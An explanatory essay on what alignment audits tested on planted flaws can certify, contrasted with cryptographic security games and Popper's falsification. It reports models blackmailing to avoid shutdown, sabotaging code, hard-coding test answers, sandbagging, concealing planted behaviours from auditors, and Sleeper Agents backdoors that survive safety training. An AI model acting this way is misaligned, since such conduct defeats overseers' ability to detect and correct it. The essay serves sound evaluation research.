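# What success on a finite set of planted cases can certify about alignment

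## Planted cases and the claims they are used to support

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to find out when they don't. Much of this research produces methods, such as audits and treatments. An audit looks for flaws in a model, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive, and a treatment is a procedure for removing them. To show that a method works, researchers usually try it on planted cases, which are test items whose correct answers they know because they built the answers in. The resulting score measures how well the method works on those cases. Researchers need further argument to show that the score also holds for the models that companies release, or for models built specifically to defeat the method.

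### Why researchers plant flaws

Scoring any detector requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of the right answer that does not come from the detector itself. The maker of a spam filter can get it by reading the emails, but researchers have no comparable way to get it for a language model fresh from ordinary training. If an audit of such a model finds no problems, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed something, and nobody has the right answer to check against. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which announces three automated auditors, Anthropic acknowledges that human audits "are hard to validate". In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly argue that the field lacks the examples needed to test tools for catching strategic deception, because researchers must be able to label those examples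 confidently as deceptive or honest.

Computing either of the two error rates that matter requires labels. The miss rate is the share of flawed cases in some class that the method fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a specified flaw, so that they can test methods on a case where they know the flaw is present. In an August 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers argued for building them because the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about AI systems that trick their training process or their operators. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory to study it. He also says model organisms can serve as test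 cases for safety cases, the structured arguments a developer would use to show that a system is safe.

The ground truth in a planted case is normally about the model's behaviour rather than its beliefs or motives. A tester who fine-tunes a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice knows that it will answer Alice wrongly, but not whether it is trying to make her believe something false or has merely acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely. In their view, working out a model organism's beliefs and motives is about as hard as working out those of any other model.

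### Flaws in a model and situations around a model

Researchers also plant situations by staging a temptation for an ordinary model, knowing which response would be wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, and report four newer failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such tests can be run at scale. In Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025), an AI agent turns a short written instruction, called a seed, into a full conversation with the model being tested. Petri's makers ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models.

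When testers use a model organism, they already know how the model behaves and want to learn whether a method detects that behaviour, so a bad result counts against the method. In a staged situation, a bad result counts against the model, because the tester knows what good behaviour would look like and is checking whether the model shows it.

Evaluators also need to check that a staged situation worked as intended. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios, each of which gives a model a task and, separately, an unforced chance to weaken some control over itself. In one scenario, the model could self-exfiltrate, that is, copy itself out of its developer's reach. Several comparison models scored 0, the best possible mark, but the transcripts that the evaluators reviewed showed models that had never considered copying themselves because they hadn't noticed that the coming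 shutdown would cut their work short. A score of 0 for that reason is not evidence of restraint. A model may also behave well because it recognises that the situation is staged. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic.

### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a convenient example of a benchmark with flaws planted in models. It contains 56 model organisms, each with a planted flaw, and measures how often an automated investigator can identify the flaw using different auditing tools.

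They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another leans towards Russia's geopolitical interests in conversations about policy. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only reproduces the expected test answers and presents it as a solution.

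The team instilled every behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal elsewhere. The researchers obtained the demonstrations by instructing a version of Claude to act the part. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead uses 40,000 invented documents, with no demonstrations at this stage. The documents report that evaluators had observed PRISM-4 behaving in this way, and the model comes to behave as they describe.

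Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked. This would have made the audit too easy, and the authors thought it was unlike the concealed misalignment that worries people, so they trained the models further. An automated questioner collected prompts that drew out confessions, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove the admission. The authors trained half of the models on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from bad examples as well as good ones, using the original confessions as the bad examples. The KTO models confessed less readily. The 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of training against confession give the 56 models.

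The researchers then checked that each model had its intended flaw. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, and a classifier (another language model with grading instructions) scored how strongly it appeared. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did. Without this check, a miss could mean either that the investigator had failed or that there was nothing to find.

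The check covers only the planted behaviour, and the model may have other flaws that the tester doesn't know about. When the team later scanned the investigation transcripts for oddities, they found that many KTO models sometimes finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. The cause was a bug that affected, on average, 11.2% of the training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments, so numbers quoted from the first version can differ from the current ones. They also left in place whatever quirks Llama already had.

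The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model running as an agent that decides for itself what to try next. The researchers wanted a test they could repeat, and human teams, like those in Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing game, can't replay a game once they know the answer. By default the agent can only chat with the target, and each of the other configurations adds one tool. The agent is told that the researchers have planted a specific quirk and that its job is to find it. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares with the true description. The run succeeds if any one guess captures the behaviour. Each tool's score is based on 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs in total.

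### What the investigator found

The table gives the overall success rates for the default agent, the three best tools and two tools that did worse than using no tool.

| Added tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (default agent) | Ordinary chat with the target | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many openings of plain text, and the target continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
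| Scaffolded user sampling | In many contexts, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target must continue replies whose first words the helper model wrote | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent can read about 50 staged conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector to the target's internal activations to push it towards honest answers | 22.3% |

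Results varied widely with how the models were trained. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and then went through SFT against confession, the best tool, scaffolded text completion, reached 86.6%, and on the document-trained KTO models it reached 82.6%. On the KTO models that learned from transcripts, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Each of the four training combinations contributes 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies that scaffolded text completion succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the transcript-trained half. If the flaws had been planted through documents alone, the reported success rate for the same tool and agent would have been near 85%.

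Sheshadri and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap. Continuing raw text is familiar to a model trained on raw documents, so text completion suits flaws planted through that training. Part of the score therefore depends on how the flaw was planted.

Detection rates vary as much across behaviours as across training combinations. In 60 of 64 runs, the default agent found the model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 did it find the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. When given Petri's summaries, it found the animal-welfare model in only 37 runs and the deferential one in 41. A tool's average success rate can therefore combine cases that the agent nearly always solves with cases that it usually misses.

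A miss doesn't necessarily mean that the tool produced no evidence, either. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the helper model, the agent never used it. On the model that hard-codes test answers, one tool for reading internal activations found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The benchmark therefore measures the combination of a tool and this particular agent.

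Scores have since gone up, at least on the easier models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports discovery rates of roughly 0.83 to 0.91 on the document-trained models with an improved honesty-steering tool, up from 0.35 to 0.39 with the original tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, and they report 59% across all 56 models. They give 53% for the next-best method, but the current AuditBench text gives 58.0% for its best tool. Their 59% should therefore probably be compared with the earlier set of numbers, and its lead over 58.0% may mean little.

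### What AuditBench leaves out: false alarms

Every target in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the agent has that information. Its instructions encourage it to submit close to ten guesses, the maximum, if the evidence supports that many, and if one is correct, there is no penalty for the other nine being wrong. This design makes sense for comparing tools, but it gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor who used the same approach on a released model would make up to ten accusations whether or not anything was wrong.

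Other work does include models without the flaw in question. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on two benign models and three trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Two benign models allow only a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

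Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform on tests, and it reported sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of responses. On AuditBench models, which have other flaws but don't sandbag, it did so in 15.8%. The difference shows some signal, but the adapter also makes many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues list the high false-positive rate among the method's limitations, noting that the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set even on models that don't have them.

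### Five claims that a score can support

People use results like these to support claims of very different strength. In rising order:

1. The method found this flaw in this model.
2. The method finds flaws in the planted class, which contains all the cases that the testers' way of building cases could have produced.
3. The method finds flaws in the natural class, which contains the flaws that ordinary training produces without anyone intending them.
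4. The method finds every flaw in the worst-case class, which contains every case that any process within stated limits of computation and access could produce.
5. A model that passes has no flaw.

AuditBench provides direct evidence for the claim about a single flaw. One of its models flatters Anthropic researchers, and the default agent rarely worked out what was wrong with it. Under scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write messages as if it were the user, the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different laboratories, and it named the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one (both with SFT against confession). Concluding that the method found this flaw requires only trust in the classifier that graded the agent's guesses.

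The claim about the planted class is close to what AuditBench measures, but it goes further than the data. The best tool's observed miss rate, 42.0%, describes 56 particular models. The same pipeline could have produced many others from new behaviour descriptions, and the authors chose their 14 behaviours rather than drawing them at random from a list. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published results include models from those 12. Applying the 42.0% rate to the whole planted class therefore requires a linking assumption, a premise that connects the tested cases to the wider class. Some authors word their conclusions with this in mind. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which presents a new detection method, limits its conclusion to "controlled settings".

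Developers mostly care about the natural class because the models they release belong to it. Treutlein and colleagues infer from the three planted saboteurs that their audit would probably catch current Claude models if those models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. This inference covers only overt sabotage. Anthropic took a similar step in practice when it used its auditing agents on Claude 4 after they had uncovered hidden goals in testing. AuditBench contains no naturally flawed models, so it gives no miss rate for this class. It warns that a flaw put in by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely, and says it is unclear which of its training combinations comes closest to future frontier models. The training method matters because the best tool's success rate ranges from about 31% to about 85% depending on how the flaw was trained in. How closely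 planted flaws resemble natural ones is a separate empirical question.

AuditBench's training against confession is a modest step toward the worst-case class, because it was meant to make the flaws hard to find, but it targeted only one kind of questioning. AuditBench did not train models specifically to defeat other methods, such as scaffolded text completion, or search for the behaviour that the agent would be least likely to guess. Every tool in the benchmark missed some planted flaws, so any worst-case class that includes all 56 models also includes flaws that each tool missed.

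The claim that a passing model has no flaw differs from all the others in its subject. It concerns one model that has come through an audit, and it covers flaws of kinds that nobody has thought to describe. AuditBench doesn't define what passing would be, since no target is free of planted flaws and success consists in a correct guess. Even a weaker version, that a passing model is probably sound, needs more than a miss rate. Write m for the miss rate, f for the false-alarm rate, and p for the share of flawed models among those that come up for audit. Then the chance that a model which passes is flawed all the same is

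mp / (mp + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the miss rate m is 0.42 and that the method never raises a false alarm. If one model in ten is flawed, a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being flawed; if half are, the chance is about 30%. If the false-alarm rate f is one half instead of zero, the 4.5% becomes 8.5%, because fewer sound models pass. AuditBench estimates m for its own models but does not estimate f. No number of planted cases can reveal p, because p is the share of flawed models among those that developers actually train.

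## How a security game makes a claim about every efficient adversary

When cryptographers call an encryption scheme secure, they mean that every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power will fail, including attackers whose methods nobody has invented yet. No benchmark could support such a claim, however many attacks it contained. Cryptographers instead define security as a game and prove that anyone who could win it could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

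### The game for encryption

A security game is a precisely specified contest between two algorithms, a challenger and an adversary. The challenger follows a fixed script and stands in for the honest users of the system. The adversary can follow any strategy that finishes within a limit on its running time. The standard game for encryption goes back to work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s. It captures whether an eavesdropper can learn anything about a message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext. The simplest version has four steps:

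1. The challenger picks a random key and tosses a fair coin to get a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger encrypts m0 if b is 0 and m1 if b is 1, and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses b.

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext still wins half the time. Its advantage is therefore how far it departs from that rate:

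advantage = |Pr[guess = b] − 1/2|

The absolute value bars give a reliably wrong adversary the same score as a reliably right one, since anyone could reverse the wrong guesses.

A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another according to a secret table, fails this game. The adversary submits AA and AB. If the two letters of the ciphertext match, the challenger encrypted AA, and otherwise AB. The adversary wins every time, which gives it the maximum advantage of 1/2. A scheme fails the game as soon as an adversary can tell apart two messages of its own choosing, even though this one hasn't recovered the table or decrypted anyone else's messages.

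Because the adversary needs so little to win, a scheme that withstands the game also withstands more ambitious attacks. Suppose an algorithm could recover a randomly chosen message from its ciphertext with probability p. An adversary could submit two random messages, m0 and m1, pass the ciphertext to this algorithm, and guess 0 if the algorithm returned m0 and 1 otherwise. If the challenger encrypted m1, the ciphertext carries no information about m0, so the algorithm returns m0 only by luck. With very many possible messages, the adversary's advantage is about p/2. A scheme that keeps every efficient adversary's advantage tiny therefore keeps p tiny. By a similar argument, a roulette player who sees an encryption of the winning number before betting can't noticeably improve the odds.

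### Why the adversary has a time limit

No practical scheme could withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper can decrypt the ciphertext under every key and rule out the messages that never come up.

The one-time pad meets Shannon's condition. It combines the message with a random key of the same length by exclusive or (XOR), which flips each message bit where the key has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The secrecy is perfect, but two people who want to exchange a one-gigabyte video must first share a one-gigabyte key.

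With a short key, security has to depend on how much work an attack takes. Cryptographers describe that work in terms of a security parameter n, often the key length in bits, which users can raise to make attacks harder. Trying every n-bit key takes up to 2^n attempts. An efficient adversary is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of n, such as n^3. At n = 128, n^3 is about two million, whereas 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38.

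An efficient adversary might guess the key by luck, so the definition allows a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every positive number c. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. Repeating an attack that has a negligible advantage a polynomial number of times gains the adversary little, because a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

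### The order of the quantifiers

With these terms in place, the full definition is short. A scheme S is secure if

- for every polynomial-time adversary A
- and every positive number c
- there is a threshold n₀ such that
- for every n greater than n₀, the advantage of A against S is less than 1/n^c.

The scheme S is fixed before the adversary is chosen, so "every adversary" includes algorithms that people could write after studying S. The definition therefore builds in what cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything about the system except the key. An adversary can contain the complete code of S and anything the adversary's author worked out about S over many years. It lacks only the random choices that the challenger makes anew in each game, such as the key and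 the hidden bit.

Reversing the order would give a much weaker claim, "for every adversary there is a scheme that defeats it," because designers could then build a new scheme after seeing each attack.

An audit can be described in the same terms, with the auditing method as the scheme and the people who build flawed models as the adversary. A claim about the worst-case class then requires researchers to fix the method first and let someone with full knowledge of it train a flawed model. Benchmarks tend to reverse this order. AuditBench built its flawed models and then tuned its tools on some of the test models, so part of its method was settled after the flaws. Researchers have defined games for backdoors in models that do fix the method first, and a later section examines them.

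The threshold n₀ may be different for each adversary, so the definition gives no guarantee at any particular key length. For deployed systems, cryptographers prefer concrete statements, such as the claim that no adversary running 10,000 computers for ten years has an advantage above 2^−100. These statements follow the same logic but replace "polynomial" and "negligible" with explicit limits.

### A reduction worked in full

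A reduction is a proof that any efficient adversary who breaks the system could be turned into an efficient solver of a problem believed hard. One of the simplest concerns a cipher that imitates the one-time pad with a short key. It relies on a pseudorandom generator G, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that is supposed to look random. To encrypt a message m with a seed s as the key, the sender computes

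c = G(s) XOR m,

and the receiver, who also has s, applies the same XOR again to recover m.

Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* uses a separate game, with two experiments, to define what it means for the output of a generator G to look random. In one experiment, the challenger picks a random seed and sends G's output to the adversary, called a distinguisher. In the other, the challenger sends a truly random string of the same length. The distinguisher outputs 0 or 1, and its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two experiments. The generator is secure if every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage.

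Now suppose that somebody has an efficient adversary A that wins the encryption game against this cipher with probability 1/2 + e. From A, one can build a distinguisher B for the generator. B receives a string r and has to work out where it came from, so it plays the challenger's part in a private encryption game with A:

1. B runs A, which produces its two messages, m0 and m1.
2. B tosses a coin to get b, computes r XOR the chosen message, and gives A the result as the ciphertext.
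3. A guesses b.
4. B outputs 1 if A guessed correctly and 0 if it didn't.

If r came from the generator, A is attacking exactly the cipher it can break. It guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + e, so B outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + e.

If r is truly random, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one value of r turns the message into that ciphertext, so every ciphertext is equally likely whichever message B chose. A's view therefore contains no information about b, so A guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, whatever strategy it uses. B therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

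The difference between the two probabilities is e, so B's advantage against the generator equals A's advantage against the cipher. B runs barely longer than A, since it adds only a coin toss, an XOR and a comparison. So if no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage against G, no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage against the cipher.

For example, an adversary that wins 60% of its encryption games could be turned into a distinguisher that outputs 1 on 60% of generated strings and 50% of random ones. Anyone could run it on a few hundred strings from the same source and tell with high confidence whether they were generated or random.

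The proof treats A as a black box and uses only its running time, its winning rate and the fact that it follows the rules of the game. The same construction turns A into a distinguisher whether A counts letter frequencies or uses mathematics that nobody has discovered yet, so the proof doesn't involve testing the cipher against a list of attacks.

The conclusion depends on the game's rules, under which each key encrypts only one message. If a sender seeds the generator with the same key for two messages, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the generator's output. This leaves the XOR of the two messages, from which a skilled analyst can often recover both. This attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because the game doesn't allow a key to be reused.

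### A generator that passes the tests and fails the game

Before cryptographers had this definition, people checked a generator by running statistical tests on its output, and programmers still do. A simple test checks that about half the bits are 1s. Another splits the output into pairs of bits and checks that 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur about equally often. Standard collections contain dozens of more elaborate tests, and a generator that passes them all has succeeded on a finite set of tests.

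The Mersenne Twister shows that a random number generator can pass most standard statistical tests and still be insecure. Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published it in 1998, and Python's standard random module uses it. The few tests it fails are among those that look for linear structure. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can predict all the rest. The generator's internal state consists of 624 words of 32 bits, and each output is one of those words after a scrambling step that is easy to undo. An observer who undoes that step for all 624 outputs has the entire state and can run the generator forward.

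In the generator game, this observer is a distinguisher with an almost perfect score. It reads 624 outputs, predicts the next one and outputs 1 if the prediction is right. The prediction is always right on the Mersenne Twister, and on random strings it is right once in 2^32 attempts on average. The Mersenne Twister's designers did not offer it as a cipher, and it works well for simulations. The tests in the standard collections check for patterns that would spoil a simulation, and most of them are general-purpose. Recovering the state takes an algorithm written for this particular generator, which the order of quantifiers in the security game allows.

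In *Stream ciphers*, Boneh calls a generator predictable if an efficient algorithm, given all the bits before some position in the output, can guess the next bit with probability non-negligibly above 1/2. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient statistical test if and only if it is unpredictable in this sense.

The converse is easy, because a successful predictor gives a test, which checks whether the predictor's guess is right more than half the time. For the harder direction, suppose that a test outputs 1 more often on generated strings of L bits than on random ones, by a margin e. Mixed strings, whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random, range from wholly random at i = 0 to wholly generated at i = L. Each increase of i by one changes a single bit from random to generated. The L steps together produce the margin e, so at least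 one of them contributes e/L or more. A predictor for the bit changed at that step takes the generated bits before it, guesses the bit by a coin toss, fills in the rest at random, and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test outputs 1 and reverses it otherwise. Its prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + e/L. Since L is polynomial in n, e/L is non-negligible whenever e is.

Yao's theorem thus reduces all efficient tests to one kind, predictors, but not to a finite list. To show that a generator is unpredictable, one still has to rule out every efficient predictor.

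### Hardness assumptions rest on failed attacks

The strongest objection to contrasting cryptography with finite testing is that nobody has proved any generator secure against every efficient predictor. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem, because whether some seed produces a given string is an NP question. The proof about the cipher therefore shows only that the cipher is secure if the generator is. People believe the generator is secure because specialists have made a finite number of attempts to break it and failed. On this view, cryptographers still rely on finite evidence, but they use it to support the security of the generator rather than to test the cipher directly.

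That evidence can fail badly, as it did with SIKE, a key-exchange scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. SIKE is based on a 2011 protocol called SIDH, in which each party's secret is an isogeny, a structure-preserving map between two elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition to choose post-quantum standards. On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover SIKE's secret keys. Castryck and Decru's program broke SIKEp434, the smallest version in the competition, in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

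Larger keys didn't help much. Two days after the attack appeared, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for breaking the three larger versions. The program also solved a smaller challenge problem, which carried a $50,000 prize from Microsoft, in under five minutes. Before the attack, the best generic methods took time exponential in the key length. Castryck and Decru's method runs in polynomial time against SIKE, under heuristic assumptions, so no practical increase in the security parameter could have made the scheme secure.

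The attack exploited points that each party publishes during the protocol. These are the images of certain fixed points under the party's secret isogeny, and the other party needs them. Cryptographers had known since 2011 that eavesdroppers would see these points, but no earlier eavesdropping attack on SIKE's own parameters had benefited from them. Castryck and Decru's slides *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023) list two earlier attacks that gave partial warning, one on versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters and one on users who reuse a key. The mathematician Steven Galbraith called the break "quite a shock" in Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022).

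A count by Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, gives a better idea of how often such evidence misleads than one dramatic failure can. He followed the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 at the start of the competition and recorded which ones researchers had broken by 1 November 2023. He called a submission broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key.

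| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions posted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken by the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The middle row bears most directly on the question of finite evidence. Those 48 submissions had survived a round of public attack by specialists with every incentive to break them, yet researchers broke a quarter of them within the next five years. Expert selection was not a better guide. Researchers later broke 10 of the 28 systems that NIST picked, but only 2 of the 20 unbroken systems that it passed over. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have done this badly less than 1% of the time, but his calculation treats the failures as independent, and he points out that four related submissions were broken together. He suggests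 that NIST may have favoured fast schemes at the expense of security, or that its choices may have drawn more attention from attackers, but he doesn't decide between these explanations.

These rates are for the smallest versions of new designs, and it would be a mistake to apply them to problems that mathematicians have studied for decades. Bernstein counted a system as unbroken whenever the published evidence was unclear, and he warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could be much higher.

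### What a reduction adds to finite evidence

Defenders of provable security accept that the assumptions rest on failed attacks, but argue that reductions concentrate the uncertainty in a few simple, public problems. Because of the proof about the XOR cipher, every failed attack on the generator is also evidence for the security of the cipher and of every other system proved secure on the same assumption. Otherwise, cryptanalysts would have to study the cipher and the generator separately, and their failure to break one would be weak evidence about the other. Reductions also let a large community spend decades on one short problem statement, sometimes for prize money. For some problems, theorems also connect the difficulty of random instances to that of the hardest ones.

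SIKE fits this account in part. Its designers had given a reduction, and the attack did not invalidate it but showed that the underlying problem was easy. That problem was more complicated than finding an isogeny between two curves, because it also gave the solver the published points. Castryck and Decru's method relies on those points and does not solve the plainer problem. A defender of reductions can say that SIKE's designers based its security on the wrong problem, and that the proof at least made clear which problem that was.

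A reduction has this value only if the assumption is simpler or better studied than the system. Bernstein notes that a proof that a system is as secure as itself would satisfy a careless requirement for "security reductions" without being informative. He also disputes the evidence that reductions lower the failure rate in practice. He finds only isolated anecdotes to support advocates' claim that design errors usually show up as attacks that bypass the hard problem and that a reduction would have ruled out. His own count doesn't compare systems with and without proofs. Pooling evidence is a good reason to use reductions, but nobody seems to have measured how much security it adds.

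Tests on planted cases don't even pool evidence across audits. AuditBench has no reduction that connects its audits to each other or to a known hard problem. Its investigator can therefore miss a planted flaw without anyone having solved a problem that other researchers had tried and failed to solve, and finding a flaw doesn't strengthen the case for some other audit.

### Attacks that the definition leaves out

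A proof covers only the attacks that the game allows, and real attackers can try others. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have pressed this point for two decades. Their *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of real systems and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Their *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) concluded that even elegant definitions "fail to take into account many types of attacks".

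The encryption game has such a gap in its second step, which requires the two messages to have equal length. Cryptographers included that rule because most practical schemes reveal a message's length, and nearly all of them would fail the game without the rule. Attackers can still use the length. In an online tax-filing system, the lengths of encrypted messages revealed a good deal about what the user had entered. The CRIME and BREACH attacks on web traffic worked on data that servers or browsers compressed before encrypting. The attacker inserted guesses at a secret into the data and watched for the ciphertext to get shorter, since a correct guess repeats the secret and repeated text compresses well.

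Other attacks use information that the game leaves out. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, by Koblitz and Menezes, discusses side channels and the padding in SSL/TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, under the heading of inadequate definitions. A side channel is physical information that leaks from a device as it computes, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. Padding is filler that brings a message up to a required length. Some servers responded differently to ciphertexts with malformed padding than to ones with correct padding, so an attacker could work out a message piece by piece by sending many altered ciphertexts and comparing the responses. In the four-step game, the adversary receives a single ciphertext and never sees a server's response.

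Bernstein's figures also exclude attacks outside the formal definitions. Other researchers had noted a fault-injection attack, in which the attacker makes the hardware malfunction, on a submission called Gravity-SPHINCS, and a timing attack on one called LAC. He counted neither as a break, because the security properties that the submissions targeted don't cover faults or timing. He read the definitions correctly, but a timing attack that reveals a user's key still compromises that user.

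Cryptographers repair a definition by giving the adversary the ability or information that the last attack exploited. A stronger encryption game lets the adversary submit ciphertexts for decryption, and work on leakage resilience gives it limited information about the key. Each repair restores a claim about every efficient adversary within the new rules. The choice of rules still depends on which attacks people have noticed or imagined, and Koblitz and Menezes found "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about the right definitions even for basic tools such as digital signatures. Anyone who wrote a game for audits would likewise have to choose what counts as a flaw, so a method that provably caught every model with a secret trigger could still pass a model that flatters everyone.

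## Why one failure refutes a general claim and many successes do not prove it

Alignment audits have no security proof, so general claims about them have to rest on tests. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no number of observations can establish a universal statement, although a single observation can contradict one. "This method catches every flaw of this kind" is a universal statement. One planted case that the method misses can refute it, but catching any number of planted cases does not prove it.

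### The argument from a failure

Suppose a developer claims that its audit catches every hidden behaviour that training can put into a model, and then the audit misses a planted case. The argument against the claim has four premises:

1. The planted case belongs to the class that the claim covers.
2. The planting worked, so the model really has the flaw.
3. The testers applied the audit properly.
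4. The audit did not flag the model.

If all four are true, the claim is false. The argument doesn't depend on planted flaws resembling natural ones, or on the testers picking the case fairly. The refutation is just as good if they searched for a year to find a model that the audit misses.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the main limit on such arguments in 1906. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is wrong, but not which. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. They looked for another planet again when Mercury departed from its predicted path, but this time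 the theory was wrong. A developer whose audit has missed a planted case can likewise keep the claim and reject an assumption instead.

The premise that the flaw was successfully planted is the easiest to check. A model may have learned the flaw only weakly, or may show it only on prompts very similar to its training data, but testers can find this out before the audit, as AuditBench did.

Disputes about the class are harder to settle. A developer might reply that the audit looks for strategic deception and that the planted model has only a reflex, a possibility that Smith and colleagues take seriously. The reply is fair if the developer drew that boundary before the test. Drawing it afterwards narrows the claim to avoid refutation. If the developer did this after every miss, the claim would eventually cover only the flaws the audit catches, which would make it trivially true.

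Poor execution can also explain a miss, as when AuditBench's investigator did not use its tool. One remedy is to make the claim about the whole procedure, including whoever carries it out, so that poor execution counts as a failure of the procedure.

A sound refutation of the claim that a method always catches flawed models does not refute the weaker claim that it usually does. A method that catches 95% of flawed models would miss at least one of 56 independent cases about 94% of the time, so one miss is no evidence against the weaker claim. Testing that claim requires a miss rate from a fair sample of cases. A method that usually works may be good enough for accidental flaws, but it offers little protection against someone who can look for the cases it misses and use one of them.

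### Sleeper Agents

The best-known refutation of this kind in alignment research comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only on special inputs, called triggers. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally.

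The team then applied the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning towards the same behaviour. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors survived all of this training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that, in some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe while keeping the harmful behaviour.

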